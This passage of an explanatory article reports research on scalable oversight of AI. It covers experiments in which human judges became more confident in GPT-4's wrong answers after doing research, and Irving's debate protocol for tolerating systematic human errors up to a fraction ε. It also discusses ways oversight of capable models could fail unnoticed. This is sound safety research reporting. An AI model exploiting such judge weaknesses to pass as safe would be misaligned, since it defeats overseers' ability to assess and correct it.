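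The second experiment gave people a much better chance to find the AI's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers judged 48 answers from GPT-4, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions got 73 percent right, compared with 74 percent for those without. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75 percent.

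People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. An AI system's wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who verifies a few of them may take this as evidence that the conclusion is true. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been wrong mostly on questions where the internet is misleading, in which case even an unbiased person could have become more confident.

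Offering a bonus didn't solve the problem. The last 39 freelancers could earn $15 for each right answer, up to about $675 in total, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. Among people without the AI-written suggestions, accuracy was 74 percent with or without the bonus. Recchia and colleagues changed some instructions when they added the bonus and didn't assign it at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Nairobi experiment.

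Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and got 73 percent right on average. Two of them, at 90 and 88 percent, beat all 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others got 50 and 58 percent. The group was small, so these scores could be luck, but they suggest that a company should let its best reviewers form their own view before showing them the AI's answers.

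In a real debate, it may be impossible to hide the AI's opinion from the judge. A judge deciding whether a highly capable model is safe will probably guess that the model's answer is yes, and may expect that answer to be right because the model is right about so much else. Her employer may also want her to conclude that the model is safe.

These experiments didn't test a full debate. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues caution that their results are limited evidence on whether scalable oversight can work in general. They also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with an AI system had outperformed both the system and people working alone. The participants in that study may have done well largely by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. This strategy stops working once the AI can correctly answer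 every question they can.

### Planning for errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the safety case, proposes a way for debate to tolerate systematic human error. He looks for rules that prevent a false claim from winning even if people are wrong about up to a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

In his version, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may also choose a class of questions, making up at most a share ε of the total, and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If this lets Bob win, Alice's case depended on answers that could have been wrong. If both systems had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob replaces.

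Suppose Alice's only evidence that a command is safe is the reviewer's belief that a folder contains test copies. Bob can mark out questions about what folders contain, reverse her answer and win. But if Alice can also show that a trial run on a copy of the database deleted no live records, Bob would have to mark out questions about trial runs too, which might exceed his limit.

Bob can't list every question he would mark, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question. The developers could then test the copy on a sample of questions to check that Bob stays within the limit. But Bob would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate began. Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this, or how well the method would work with realistic computing power.

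The great advantage of this proposal is that it doesn't require people to judge better when more is at stake. A judge who is wrong about 1 percent of questions, whatever the stakes, is good enough as long as ε is at least 1 percent of the right set of questions.

The cryptographer Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answer to check people's judgments against. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from teams of experts with more time, and compare these with the judge's. Or they could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing."

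Comparing the judge with experts will miss any errors they share. If the judge is wrong about 5 percent of questions and the experts make the same mistakes on 3 percent, they will disagree on only 2 percent, and the developers would set ε too low. Irving's other option is riskier because it sets ε by how much error the debates can tolerate rather than how often people are wrong. If debates stop being useful once ε exceeds 1 percent, but people are wrong about 3 percent of questions, the protection fails without anyone noticing.

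Dai also worried that Bob might have too much power. He imagined a debate about whether a computer program will stop running. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob could reject every one of them without reaching his limit. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but the same problem could arise with the reviewer's database. If only one in a million of the questions people answer is about that database, Bob could reject every answer about it, and Alice could never show that any command was safe.

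Developers could instead measure Bob's limit against the questions that come up in the debates, so that he could reject only a small share of the relevant answers. But the debaters choose those questions, so a judge's record on ordinary questions wouldn't show how often she is wrong on the ones the debaters choose.

Irving notes that developers can at least find out what these questions are by watching the trained systems debate. They could then test the judges on a sample that experts can answer, and test them separately on the questions that decide the most serious cases. To be 95 percent confident that judges are wrong about fewer than 0.1 percent of such questions, developers would need to see them answer about 3,000 without a mistake.
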